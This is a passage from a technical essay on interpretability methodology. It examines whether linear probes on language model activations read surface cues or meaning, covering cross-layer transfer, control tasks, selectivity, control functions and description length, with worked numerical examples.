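Accuracy on familiar questions is at least 0.95 from layer 4 onwards, so it doesn't show what changes between layers 16 and 20. The paper describes transfer up to layer 16 as near chance, but this is too strong for layer 8, where the scores are 0.650 and 0.700. Each nonsense set has 160 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so both scores are clearly above 0.5. Transfer then falls before it rises again, which doesn't fit a smooth progression from surface cues to meaning.

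The scores for layer 24 are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose that layer after seeing the transfer results. But layers 20 and 28 also score much higher than layer 16, so selection alone doesn't explain the rise in later layers.

The paper's suggestion that the early probes relied on the particular things in the questions is less certain. The two benchmarks differ in the form of their questions as well as in vocabulary, and either difference could make an early probe fail. Another experiment in the paper shows how much form matters. Probes fitted at layer 16 to five phrasings of the same 80 questions, including a passive version and a Chinese one, were each tested on the other four phrasings. Each probe was perfect on its own phrasing, but accuracy on the others averaged 0.672, and several pairs were at chance. The paper didn't repeat this at layer 24, so it is unclear whether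 later probes depend less on phrasing.

### Rules and words in the same layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, changed the vocabulary and kept the form fixed. Their sequences follow one of six patterns, such as ABBA, which appears as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. Each input has two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. One probe is trained to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested on the other. The vocabularies share no words, so memorising words can't help. A second probe has to identify the last visible word.

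In Qwen3-8B, the pattern probe did best in the middle layers, while the word probe did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues report the same general trend in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, although it was broader and noisier in Gemma. They ran both probes on the same inputs, which supports a shift from words to relations much more directly than tracking only the concept, as most studies do.

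A probe can sometimes succeed on the pattern task without using the examples. The three visible words narrow the six patterns to two. If they are "cat dog dog", the pattern must be ABBA or ABBB. A probe that detects only which of those three words repeat can therefore reach 50%, compared with 17% for random guessing. Such a probe still detects a relation between words rather than the particular words, but accuracy must exceed 50% to show that a layer encodes the full pattern.

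Both probes read what a layer adds to the residual stream, h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ), rather than the stream itself, which also makes the word probe's decline easy to misread. If a middle layer adds nothing about the word "dog", the word probe fails on that layer's update, but a probe on the full activation could still detect what earlier layers wrote about the word. The result shows where the model writes each kind of information, whereas cross-layer transfer also depends on how long that information stays in the stream.

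### From same-layer tests to cross-layer transfer

Researchers tested the probes that failed on negated statements and nonsense words on new data, but at the same layer where they had trained them. They also kept the pattern probes at their original layer. These results support the premise that early probes can rely on something shallower than the concept, but they don't validate cross-layer transfer as a way to detect this. Poulis and colleagues did compare layers, but they compared the probes' weights and did not score a probe from one layer on another layer's activations.

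The outcome of such a test is hard to predict even for the city statements. Suppose that by layer 25 the general truth direction explains 0.50 of the truth-related variance and the polarity-dependent one 0.05, and that neither direction has moved since layer 7. The layer-7 probe then has a cosine of 0.70 with the best probe for layer 25. If true and false statements are again six standard deviations apart, it scores 0.999 on plain statements at layer 25. It transfers almost perfectly because it also contains some of the general direction, but at its own layer it ranks negated statements backwards. A researcher would need negated statements, which are a conflict set for this cue, to discover the problem, because plain statements alone would not reveal it.

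To measure how well the method works, researchers would need to plant a known shortcut in some training sets but not others, train probes on both kinds at every layer, and compare the transfer scores. None of the studies described here does this, so they give no estimate of how often poor transfer would reveal a shortcut or how often it would cast doubt on a sound probe.

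## When a probe transfers across layers and still reads a surface cue

A probe that detects the word "not" can score as well at a late layer as at an early one, because the residual stream carries the cue forward unless a later layer cancels it. In the two-axis example, the probe that used only the cue scored 0.92 at both layers. We should therefore expect both a probe for meaning and a probe for a cue to transfer successfully. Transfer would distinguish them only if models reliably erased or moved cues in later layers.

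### How much of a cue survives

In theory, every word and comma of a prompt can be recovered from a model's activations at any layer, so a surface cue is never completely lost. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in transformers that generate text, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from its tokens' activations at a single layer.

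But the theorem guarantees only that the activations differ, and the difference may be too small for a probe to use. The reconstruction algorithm runs the model on one candidate token after another until the activation matches, whereas a linear probe only computes a single weighted sum of the activation's values. The activations can therefore preserve a cue that a linear probe can't read, or can read only along a new direction.

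A researcher can measure how much of a transferred probe's separation carries over from the layer it was trained on by comparing the separation at the two layers. Suppose a probe trained on layer 10 separates the classes by 2.0 there and by 2.1 at layer 25. The layers in between contributed only 0.1, so the good score at layer 25 adds little new evidence.

Measuring how much later layers add to the separation doesn't show whether the probe reads a surface cue or meaning. If later layers add to it, they may be writing the cue again, for example when attention copies it from another token. If they add nothing, the probe may still read meaning, because a model that has computed by layer 10 whether a sentence is true doesn't have to compute it again.

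### Numbers that stay readable across layers

The clearest case of broad transfer involves numbers. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a model represents a number the same way at every layer. They ran ordinary text from eight datasets, including recipes, legal documents and maths problems, through six models from three families. They then trained probes to recover a number's value from its token's activation. The numbers ranged from 0 to 999, and each was a single token.

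Earlier work had found that models encode numbers in wave-like patterns, so the researchers built waves into the probe. It turns the activation into features z₁, z₂ and so on, each a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and scores every candidate number n:

score(n) = z₁ · a₁ sin(f₁n + φ₁) + z₂ · a₂ sin(f₂n + φ₂) + …

The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score. Training sets the weights behind each feature and the amplitude a, frequency f and phase φ of each wave. A slow wave helps distinguish small numbers from large ones, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers helps identify the last digit.

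An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each number, so it can't learn to recognise a number missing from its training data. The waves give every number a score, so Štefánik and colleagues could test the probe entirely on numbers it wasn't trained on. In most tests it identified more than 90% of them, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

They then tested each layer's probe on the other layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The probes worked very well on both nearby and distant layers, except when the first or last layer was involved. This fits the near-perfect scores of their all-but-one probes in the middle layers.

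This transfer doesn't show that the probe reads meaning, because the input token fixes the value. The token "37" always stands for 37, so a lookup table with 1,000 entries would give every answer correctly without any processing by the model. Štefánik and colleagues credit the consistency mainly to the residual stream. When they probed the parts of each layer separately, the output of attention largely broke the wave pattern and the feed-forward part largely restored it, while the residual stream carried the pattern past both.

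Probes transferred badly between layer 0 and the hidden layers, which complicates this account. The value is already present at layer 0, because the embedding table encodes numbers as waves, with the same dominant frequencies in all the models the researchers compared. But the researchers found that the information at layer 0 is spread over many features, whereas probes on the hidden layers need only a few. The model seems to recode the number once, near the start, and then carry the new code forward. The probes on both sides of the resulting boundary in the matrix read the same property of the same token, so the boundary doesn't mark a change from surface to meaning.

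### Whether a number's value is a surface cue

One could reply that numerical value is itself a meaning. A bag-of-words model treats "not" as just a string of letters, but a probe that gets unseen numbers right must have found something systematic about quantity. Such codes also seem to affect what a model writes. When Štefánik and colleagues pushed the activations on failed arithmetic problems towards the wave pattern of the correct result, they corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division.

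The reply is fair, and the held-out results do show that the probe learned more than a list. The steering experiment is weaker support because it concerned the results of calculations, while the transfer matrices concern numbers already in the input. The researchers also supplied the right answer and reported the best steering strength for each layer.

Whether a number's value counts as a surface cue depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For example, a truth probe trained on statements about city populations could score well by detecting large numbers if the false figures tend to be too high. A number's value is part of a statement's meaning, but it isn't the statement's truth. The results above suggest that a direction for value would transfer across most of the model's layers, so the probe would pass the layer test despite having learned the wrong concept.

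The number probes also show that a probe can transfer between layers without transferring between kinds of text. Štefánik and colleagues trained some probes on templates such as "x1 + x2 =". These probes transferred strongly between layers when tested on other sums, although less so in OLMo 2 1B than in the other models. But the template-trained probes for Llama 3.2 1B did not generalise to ordinary prose, whereas probes trained on prose worked on both kinds of text. Something in the template-trained probes was specific to the templates, and testing them on other layers didn't reveal it.

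### Word identity at different depths

The layer test is safer if surface cues fade after the early layers. The idea that they do came from work on BERT, and newer experiments only partly support it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* tests 25 models with probes that identify a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, so that "walk" and "walked" count as the same) from the activation at the word's position. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on English text for six of these models.

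| Model | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.914 | 0.805 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.309 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |

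*Model Internal Sleuthing* concludes that lexical identity weakens with depth. This describes BERT and DeBERTa well, which process text in both directions and lose 35 and 60 points. The decline is much smaller in the other four models, which generate text. Llama-3-8B loses less than 12 points and barely changes between a quarter and three quarters of the way up. Generalizing from BERT therefore overstates how much lexical identity later layers lose in the models that people now probe.

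These probes did nearly as well at predicting a random label the researchers had assigned to each word form. In Llama-3-8B, the gap between the two scores never exceeded 0.15 at the five depths. That makes the scores weak evidence that models represent dictionary forms as such. The point about cues still holds, because a probe can predict a random label only if its input identifies the word.

The same probes recovered inflection, such as plural or past tense, with 0.91 to 0.98 accuracy at every depth in all six models. Conneau and colleagues classed tense as semantic, but it could easily serve as a surface cue. If most of the true sentences in a dataset were in the past tense, a probe could use tense to identify them at any layer.

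*Model Internal Sleuthing* also gives direct evidence that information about words persists because the residual stream carries it forward. In the middle layers, lexeme probes trained on attention outputs fell to an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for probes trained on the residual stream. Attention therefore adds little information about which word is present at those layers, but the residual stream still contains that information from earlier layers.

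### Errors that follow wording

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how often shared words override meaning. They used triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor with almost the same words as the sentence but a different meaning. For "the dog chases the cat", the paraphrase could be "the cat is fleeing from the dog" and the distractor "the cat chases the dog". A layer passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. They tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two sentence encoders.

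Wording caused errors at every depth. The errors became less frequent in the upper layers but remained common there when the distractor changed an attribute or a relation rather than a name. Even the encoders, which were trained specifically to compare meanings, struggled with those distractors.

The researchers also trained probes to identify each token from its own activation. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B show a similar dip and recovery in the table above, so the pattern isn't limited to one set of probes.

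Oddly, wording errors peaked at about the depth where tokens were hardest to identify. A token probe is trained to find the directions that best identify words, while the triplet test compares whole activations, including everything unrelated to wording. A layer can also fail the triplet test because it represents meaning poorly. Scores on several standard semantic tasks dipped or stagnated at the same depth, so the peak is as consistent with a weak representation of meaning as with a strong representation of wording. The peak was also clearest when Rizwan and colleagues averaged over all tokens. When they used only the last token, performance mostly stagnated in the middle layers or improved slowly.

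There is also evidence for the older picture. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) ran the tasks from Conneau and colleagues on six text-generating models from the OPT and Pythia families. Surface features became harder to extract in deeper layers, and semantic features were easiest to extract around the middle layers.

The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement. The carry-forward objection is strongest for probes that average over all tokens, because the average includes the cue's own position, where the residual stream contains the cue from the start. Cheng and colleagues instead probed the last token, so attention has to bring the cue there from earlier in the sentence before the residual stream can carry it to later layers.

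These three studies trained a new probe at each layer or compared activations within a layer. None of them moved a probe between layers, so a cue they found at both layers 5 and 25 may lie along a different direction in each. They show that lexical information isn't confined to early layers, but they didn't measure how often a word probe would transfer.

### Length already written and length still to come

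"Length" can mean the length of the text a model has already processed or of the answer it is about to write, and the two behave very differently across layers. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method that helps models respect word limits, probed both in Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, the probes predicted the length of the finished response from the activation at its first token and, separately, from the activation at its last token.

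The probe did well from layer 2 onwards at the last token, where the text already exists. At the first token, it found almost nothing in the shallow layers, and then its accuracy rose sharply around layer 10.

The length of a sentence in a truth dataset resembles the last-token case because it is a property of text already present. A probe that relies on length could therefore find the cue at almost any layer. The decline in BERT and in the models that Cheng and colleagues studied need not contradict this, because those tasks required the probe to choose between a few narrow length ranges. A correlation over responses of very different lengths can stay high even if the model represents length less exactly.

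Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, studied the second kind of length by training linear probes to predict how many tokens of an answer remain. The probes' error on school maths problems in Qwen3-4B was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network and levelled off in the upper third. This agrees with the first-token result in *LARFT*, although each study traced the pattern in only one model.

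Remaining length differs from a surface cue that happens to appear late, because the remaining tokens haven't been written yet and can't be counted from the input. But a quantity that emerges late can still be partly predictable from surface cues. In Llama-3.1-8B, always guessing the median answer length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A baseline that used the length and words of the prompt reduced this to 50.5, and a probe on the prompt's last token reduced it to 42.3. Half of the probe's improvement was thus available from the surface of the question.

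The same ambiguity affects their most striking result. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution, the probe's estimate of the remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average, compared with a change of about −1 at matched positions. The model's activations may have encoded that more work remained. But Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have been responding to the word "Wait" itself, which tends to precede long continuations.

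Probes trained on counting exercises had a clearer shortcut. In a countdown to zero, the number just written almost completely determines how many tokens are left, so a probe can succeed by reading that number. In 22 tests across three models, no probe trained on counting predicted the remaining length of ordinary answers better than a constant guess. Given what Štefánik and colleagues found about numbers, such a probe would probably transfer well between the middle layers, although nobody has run that test.

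### What successful transfer rules out

Transfer does rule out some explanations. If a probe trained at layer 15 works on unseen texts at ten other layers, its success can't depend on an outlier coordinate or a pattern of noise that exists only at layer 15. Gilg and colleagues use their transfer results in this limited way, to argue that their experiments act on an axis shared by many layers.

Transfer can also show that a probe's transferred score doesn't depend on a particular cue, if the test layer no longer encodes that cue linearly. The score is a weighted sum of the test layer's activation, so it can't depend on a cue that no weighted sum predicts. To check whether the cue is still linearly encoded, a researcher trains a new probe for it at the test layer, using only texts with the same label. Mixing the labels would make the check unreliable, because any direction that predicts the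 label also predicts a cue correlated with it. Even if the new probe fails, the original probe may have used the cue at its own layer alongside a better feature. The argument will seldom apply, because words, inflection and length often remain readable into the last layers, and a shortcut based on the format of the text can appear at every layer tested.

Transfer to a very early layer can even be evidence that a probe reads surface cues. Suppose a truth probe trained on averaged activations at layer 20 separates true from false sentences by 2.5 there, and by 1.5 when applied unchanged to averaged activations at layer 0. Its score at layer 0 is a bag-of-words score, and the residual stream carries that separation forward in full, so 60% of the separation at layer 20 was already present in the words before the model processed them.

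## Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how easily a probe can memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

### Random labels for word types

The method was designed for tasks that label every word of a sentence, such as identifying its part of speech. A word type is a distinct word, such as "dog", however often it occurs. To build the control task, the researcher takes these steps:

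1. List every word type in the data.
2. Draw a random label for each type from the labels of the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of the type that label, whatever sentence it is in.
4. Train the probe on the control labels, with the same activations, data split and settings as before.
5. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

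Suppose the draw makes "dog" a verb in every training and test sentence. Grammar can't predict this, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and have learned its label in training. It can do no better than chance on words that weren't in the training data. If 90% of the test words also occur in training and there are ten equally likely labels, the highest expected control accuracy is 90% + 10% × 0.1 = 91%.

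Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the control labels, and another scores 96% and 90%. Their selectivities are 35 and 6 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real labels, but that accuracy is weaker evidence about the model because the probe is better at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang drew the control tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so that guessing the most common tag works about equally well in both tasks. They also built a control for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The possible answers in this task vary with sentence length, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

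### Results for two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. The untrained model in the table is the same kind of network with random weights, and it takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Activations | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
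| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| First layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Second layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained model | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
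| Untrained model | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On the first layer, replacing the linear probe with one that had a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered selectivity by 21.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units recovered part of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, made no useful difference.

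The larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. After inspecting errors by hand, Hewitt and Liang hypothesised that the larger probe detected signs of plurality and signs of a name separately, then combined them. If so, the less selective probe was also more easily misled by the final "s".

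The comparison between layers is harder to interpret. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer but 5.4 points more selective, entirely because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there because the layer is closer to the input. But selectivity would rise with depth in any model whose later layers make words harder to identify, even if the layers represented parts of speech equally well. A rise in selectivity between layers therefore does not by itself show that the later layer represents the concept better.

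### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where ranking probes by selectivity gave the opposite order from ranking them with an untrained model. They compared two ordinary probes for GPT-2 with a prompting method, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens so that GPT-2 produces the part of speech as its next token. The first three columns of figures are for the trained GPT-2.

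| Method | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Real accuracy, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting was the least selective of the three methods. Yet on the untrained GPT-2 it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learned the least on its own. Li and colleagues questioned the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Every method had lower control accuracy on the untrained model than on the trained one, falling from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe. A method can memorise labels only for words it can recognise, and training GPT-2 had made the words easier to recognise.

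The untrained model isn't a neutral test either, because prompting works through GPT-2's own layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that random weights may prevent prompting from working at all. The two ordinary probes also had different inputs, since the linear one used only the last layer and the other used a learned mixture of all the layers. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which method is best, but it shows that low selectivity can be due to the model as well as the probe.

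Selectivity can be negative. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured the selectivity of linear probes for 12 properties of text during the training of two Pythia models. Two of the properties were the distance from a word to the word it depends on and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. For both, selectivity was negative at all 19 training stages they examined. They explain that the probes could easily read word identity, which is all the control task requires, whereas distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence.

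The models may still contain the information despite these negative values. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise random labels for words, not how much of its accuracy on the real task came from memorising. A probe for grammatical depth may rely almost entirely on context, but its ability to memorise still lowers its selectivity, even though memorising hardly helps with the real task. Wang and colleagues found that selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training, and they advise caution when it is negative overall.

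### When no word appears in both training and test data

Five of the properties were statistics about how often tokens occur alone or in sequence, such as the probability of a token given the one before it. For these, Wang and colleagues put different tokens, pairs or triples in the training and test sets, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorise. Its R², the share of variation that a probe explains, was negative throughout, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

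Subtracting the control probe's negative R² made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For some properties, selectivity exceeded 1, the maximum possible R². Suppose the real probe has an R² of 0.8, and the control probe's predictions are unrelated to the test labels but have half their variance. The control probe's mean squared error is then 1.5 times the variance of the labels, so its R² is −0.5 and selectivity is 1.3. The extra 0.5 is not evidence about the concept. With a split like this, the real score is easier to interpret on its own.

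In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left out control tasks for a related reason. Their linear probes predicted how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple", and no word appeared in both the training and the test data. They argue that memorising the training words can't help a probe with the test words, so they didn't need control tasks to check for memorisation.

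That argument is right for whole words, but a probe might memorise final tokens instead. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the word-level probe reads the last one, and different words can end in the same token. A probe could learn that words ending in the token "ness" contain at least two of the letter "s" without detecting any spelling in the activation. A control with a random label for each final token would show how much a probe can memorise this way. A probe could also use word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. The sampling procedure that Datta and colleagues describe balances letter counts but not word lengths.

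### Random labels for whole texts

A probe for truth or deception labels whole texts, and texts rarely repeat, so they have no obvious equivalent of a word type. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of sentences. One substitute is to give each text its own random label, but this changes what the control measures. The label of a held-out text is then unrelated to anything in the training data, so even a probe with unlimited capacity would be at chance on average. Selectivity reduces to

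selectivity = accuracy on real labels − chance

which restates the accuracy.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions from the activations of five vision-language models. For the control task, they labelled each question with a random letter from A to D. At the point where the models produce their answers, the probes were right 48.7% to 69.1% of the time, and selectivity was above 25 points for every model. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the result was not due to the probe's capacity. But a much larger probe would also have scored about 25% on the held-out control labels, so the control could not have detected an effect of capacity.

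The control labels also had a different distribution from the real ones. The four letters were equally likely in the control, but the correct answer was A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A would be right 37% of the time. The weakest probe beat that baseline by less than 12 points, which is less than half of its reported selectivity. Drawing the control labels in the same proportions as the real ones, as Hewitt and Liang did, makes such comparisons fairer.

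Random labels drawn separately for each text have other uses. The probe's accuracy on its training texts shows whether it has enough capacity to memorise them, and repeated shuffles give a permutation baseline. When texts share something that a probe could memorise, the researcher can assign random labels by that shared feature, as with word types. In the data about cities, each city would get one random label, shared by all the sentences about it. If the control probe then beats chance on held-out sentences, the split allows it to memorise labels for cities.

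### A shortcut with high selectivity

Suppose a truth probe uses only sentence length and is right 92% of the time, because most of the true sentences in the data are short. If each sentence gets a random control label, the probe's held-out accuracy on the control task is 50% and its selectivity is 42 points. That would normally count as a strong result, although the probe uses no information about meaning. The random labels are unrelated to length as well as to truth, so subtracting the control accuracy doesn't remove what the length shortcut adds to the score.

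Labels drawn by word type can miss shortcuts in the same way. Wang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Each sentence had one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The labels on the box". Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time. A lookup table that gave the most common answer for the last token before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached about 93%.

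The last token is probably so informative because it is often one of the misleading nouns, and when that noun is singular, the verb tends to be plural. A probe could exploit this without identifying the subject. Wang and colleagues gave each last token a random label in their control. This measures how well the probe can memorise individual tokens, but it removes the general rule that the verb tends to have the opposite number from the last noun. If the probe used that rule on the real task, the rule would raise its selectivity.

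### Building a control around the suspected cue

Control labels that test for a particular shortcut have to preserve the cue's relation to the real labels and randomise everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for position in a text. They had two models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and took the activation at each reasoning token. They then inserted each activation into a second run of the model, which had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct.

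Linear probes predicted this outcome with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. However, activations from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to check for this:

- The first gave every position one random label, which applied to all the questions in a task. The control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.615 in Llama and 0.599 in Qwen.
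- The second kept the real labels but shuffled them among activations at the same position. Every position kept its success rate, but which questions succeeded was now random. The control probes averaged 0.552 and 0.532.

The second control is the better test of whether the probes rely on position alone. The first control measures how well a probe can identify positions, but its labels vary randomly from one position to the next, unlike the real success rate. In the second, position is related to the shuffled labels in the same way as to the real ones, so a probe that used only position would do equally well on both, and its selectivity would be about zero. The actual selectivities averaged 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen and were positive for all 50 probes, so position alone doesn't explain the results.

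Neither control covers the content of the token at each position. For example, if activations at digits led to the correct answer more often than those at other tokens, a probe could use that and still have high selectivity.

The second design works for any cue that a researcher can measure:

1. Record the cue's value for every text, such as its length range or whether it contains "not".
2. Within the training set, group the texts by that value and shuffle the real labels inside each group. Do the same separately within the test set.
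3. Train a control probe on the shuffled labels, with the same layer, token position and settings as the real probe.
4. Score it on the shuffled test labels and subtract the result from the real probe's score.
5. Repeat with several shuffles and report the average and spread.

In the data about cities, 300 of the 350 sentences that contain "not" are false, as are 200 of the 650 that don't. Shuffling the labels within each of these two groups leaves those numbers unchanged, so the rule "false if it contains *not*" still classifies 75% of the sentences correctly. A probe that makes the same predictions as the rule has a selectivity of 0 against this control. Its selectivity would be 25 points against a control that gives each sentence a random label.

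The probe based on length behaves the same way. If the researcher shuffles the labels among sentences of the same length, the probe is still right 92% of the time, and its selectivity falls from 42 points to 0.

The groups should be neither too wide nor too narrow. If a group covers lengths from 5 to 20 tokens, the real labels may vary with length inside it while the shuffled ones don't, and then a probe that uses only length will have positive selectivity. If each group contains a single text, shuffling changes nothing, and every probe will have a selectivity of 0.

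A strong cue also limits how high selectivity can be. If length alone gives the right answer 92% of the time, even a perfect truth probe can have a selectivity of at most about 8 points. As with a surface baseline, a probe can beat this control and still use the cue.

A control like this can also help interpret a transfer matrix. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested both their real probes and the control probes from the second design on tasks the probes weren't trained on. The control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.518 in Llama and 0.507 in Qwen, and the real probes scored 0.145 and 0.123 higher. For transfer between layers, a researcher can train control probes on the same shuffled labels at every layer and build a second matrix from their scores. Where the two matrices have similar scores, the cue may be enough to explain the transfer.

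### Control functions

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed changing the activation instead of the labels. A control function c keeps only part of the information in an activation h, such as the identity of the word. The researcher then compares how much the full activation and the reduced version reveal about the label z. As Belinkov presents it, the measure is

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

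Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Because c(h) is computed from h, the information in h divides into two parts:

I(z; h) = I(z; c(h)) + I(z; h | c(h))

The last term equals the gain, which is the information h adds about the label once c(h) is known. In theory, the gain can therefore never be negative, unlike selectivity.

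Whether the gain exposes a shortcut depends on what c keeps. Suppose again that length predicts truth 92% of the time, that the two labels are equally common, and that both kinds of error are equally likely. A label then carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the length reduces this to

−0.92 log₂ 0.92 − 0.08 log₂ 0.08 = 0.40 bits

so length provides 0.60 bits of information. If the activation reveals nothing else about truth and c keeps only the identity of the last token, which is always a full stop, the gain is 0.60 bits and appears to support the probe. If c keeps the length, the gain is 0. A control function therefore detects a shortcut only if the researcher suspects the cue and builds c to preserve it. Belinkov reports that later work by Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

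Researchers can't calculate mutual information exactly for activations, so they estimate it with a probe:

I(z; h) ≥ entropy of the labels − cross-entropy of the probe

Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities the probe assigns, as well as on which label it ranks first. One probe in *Cosine Misleads* was right 66.0% of the time, but its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats (a unit like bits), slightly more than the labels' entropy of 1.267 nats, so the estimate of its information was zero. The gain is a difference between two such estimates, so in practice it can be too high, too low or even negative.

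Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of the total information about the label. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest the opposite. Using the most complex probe also makes layers harder to compare. If an activation determines the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the last token, it contains all the prompt's information about the label. The true mutual information is then the same at every layer, and only the effort needed to extract it differs.

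### Description length

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring that effort together with accuracy, by asking how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, sender and receiver divide the texts into blocks. The sender transmits the labels of the first block without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to shorten the message for the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue. The total length is

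L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + …]

where t₁ is the number of texts in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next one. A probe that learns quickly and predicts well gives a short message. Another version adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels.

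Description length helps to detect memorising. If every word type has its own random label, a probe has to learn each one separately, so the labels take many bits to encode until the probe has been trained on most of the types. Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different description lengths. Belinkov reports that Voita and Titov's measure revealed such differences on control tasks.

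Description length can favour shortcuts, and it doesn't detect them. Suppose 1,000 sentences are half true and half false, so that their labels take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. One probe has learned to use sentence length after the first 100 sentences and is right 92% of the time from then on, with accurate probabilities. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the remaining 900 take 0.40 bits each, for a total of about 460. Another probe detects truth itself and reaches the same accuracy, but it is at chance until it has seen 500 sentences, so its total is about 700 bits. The shortcut gets the better result because sentence length is easier to learn than truth.

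As with the other measures, the researcher has to include the cue in the test explicitly. One way, as in conditional probing, is to give the receiver each sentence's length and check whether the activations still shorten the message that encodes the labels. If the labels take 460 bits to encode with or without the activations, the activations have added nothing beyond what sentence length already provides.

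## Testing on data where cue and meaning disagree

A probe can score well above a surface baseline and still use the cue. A researcher can check for this by testing the same probe on data where the cue no longer matches the label, because a probe that relies on the cue will make mistakes there.

### Building the data

The sentences about cities fall into four cells.

| | Contains "not" | No "not" |
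|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 450 |
| False | 300 | 200 |

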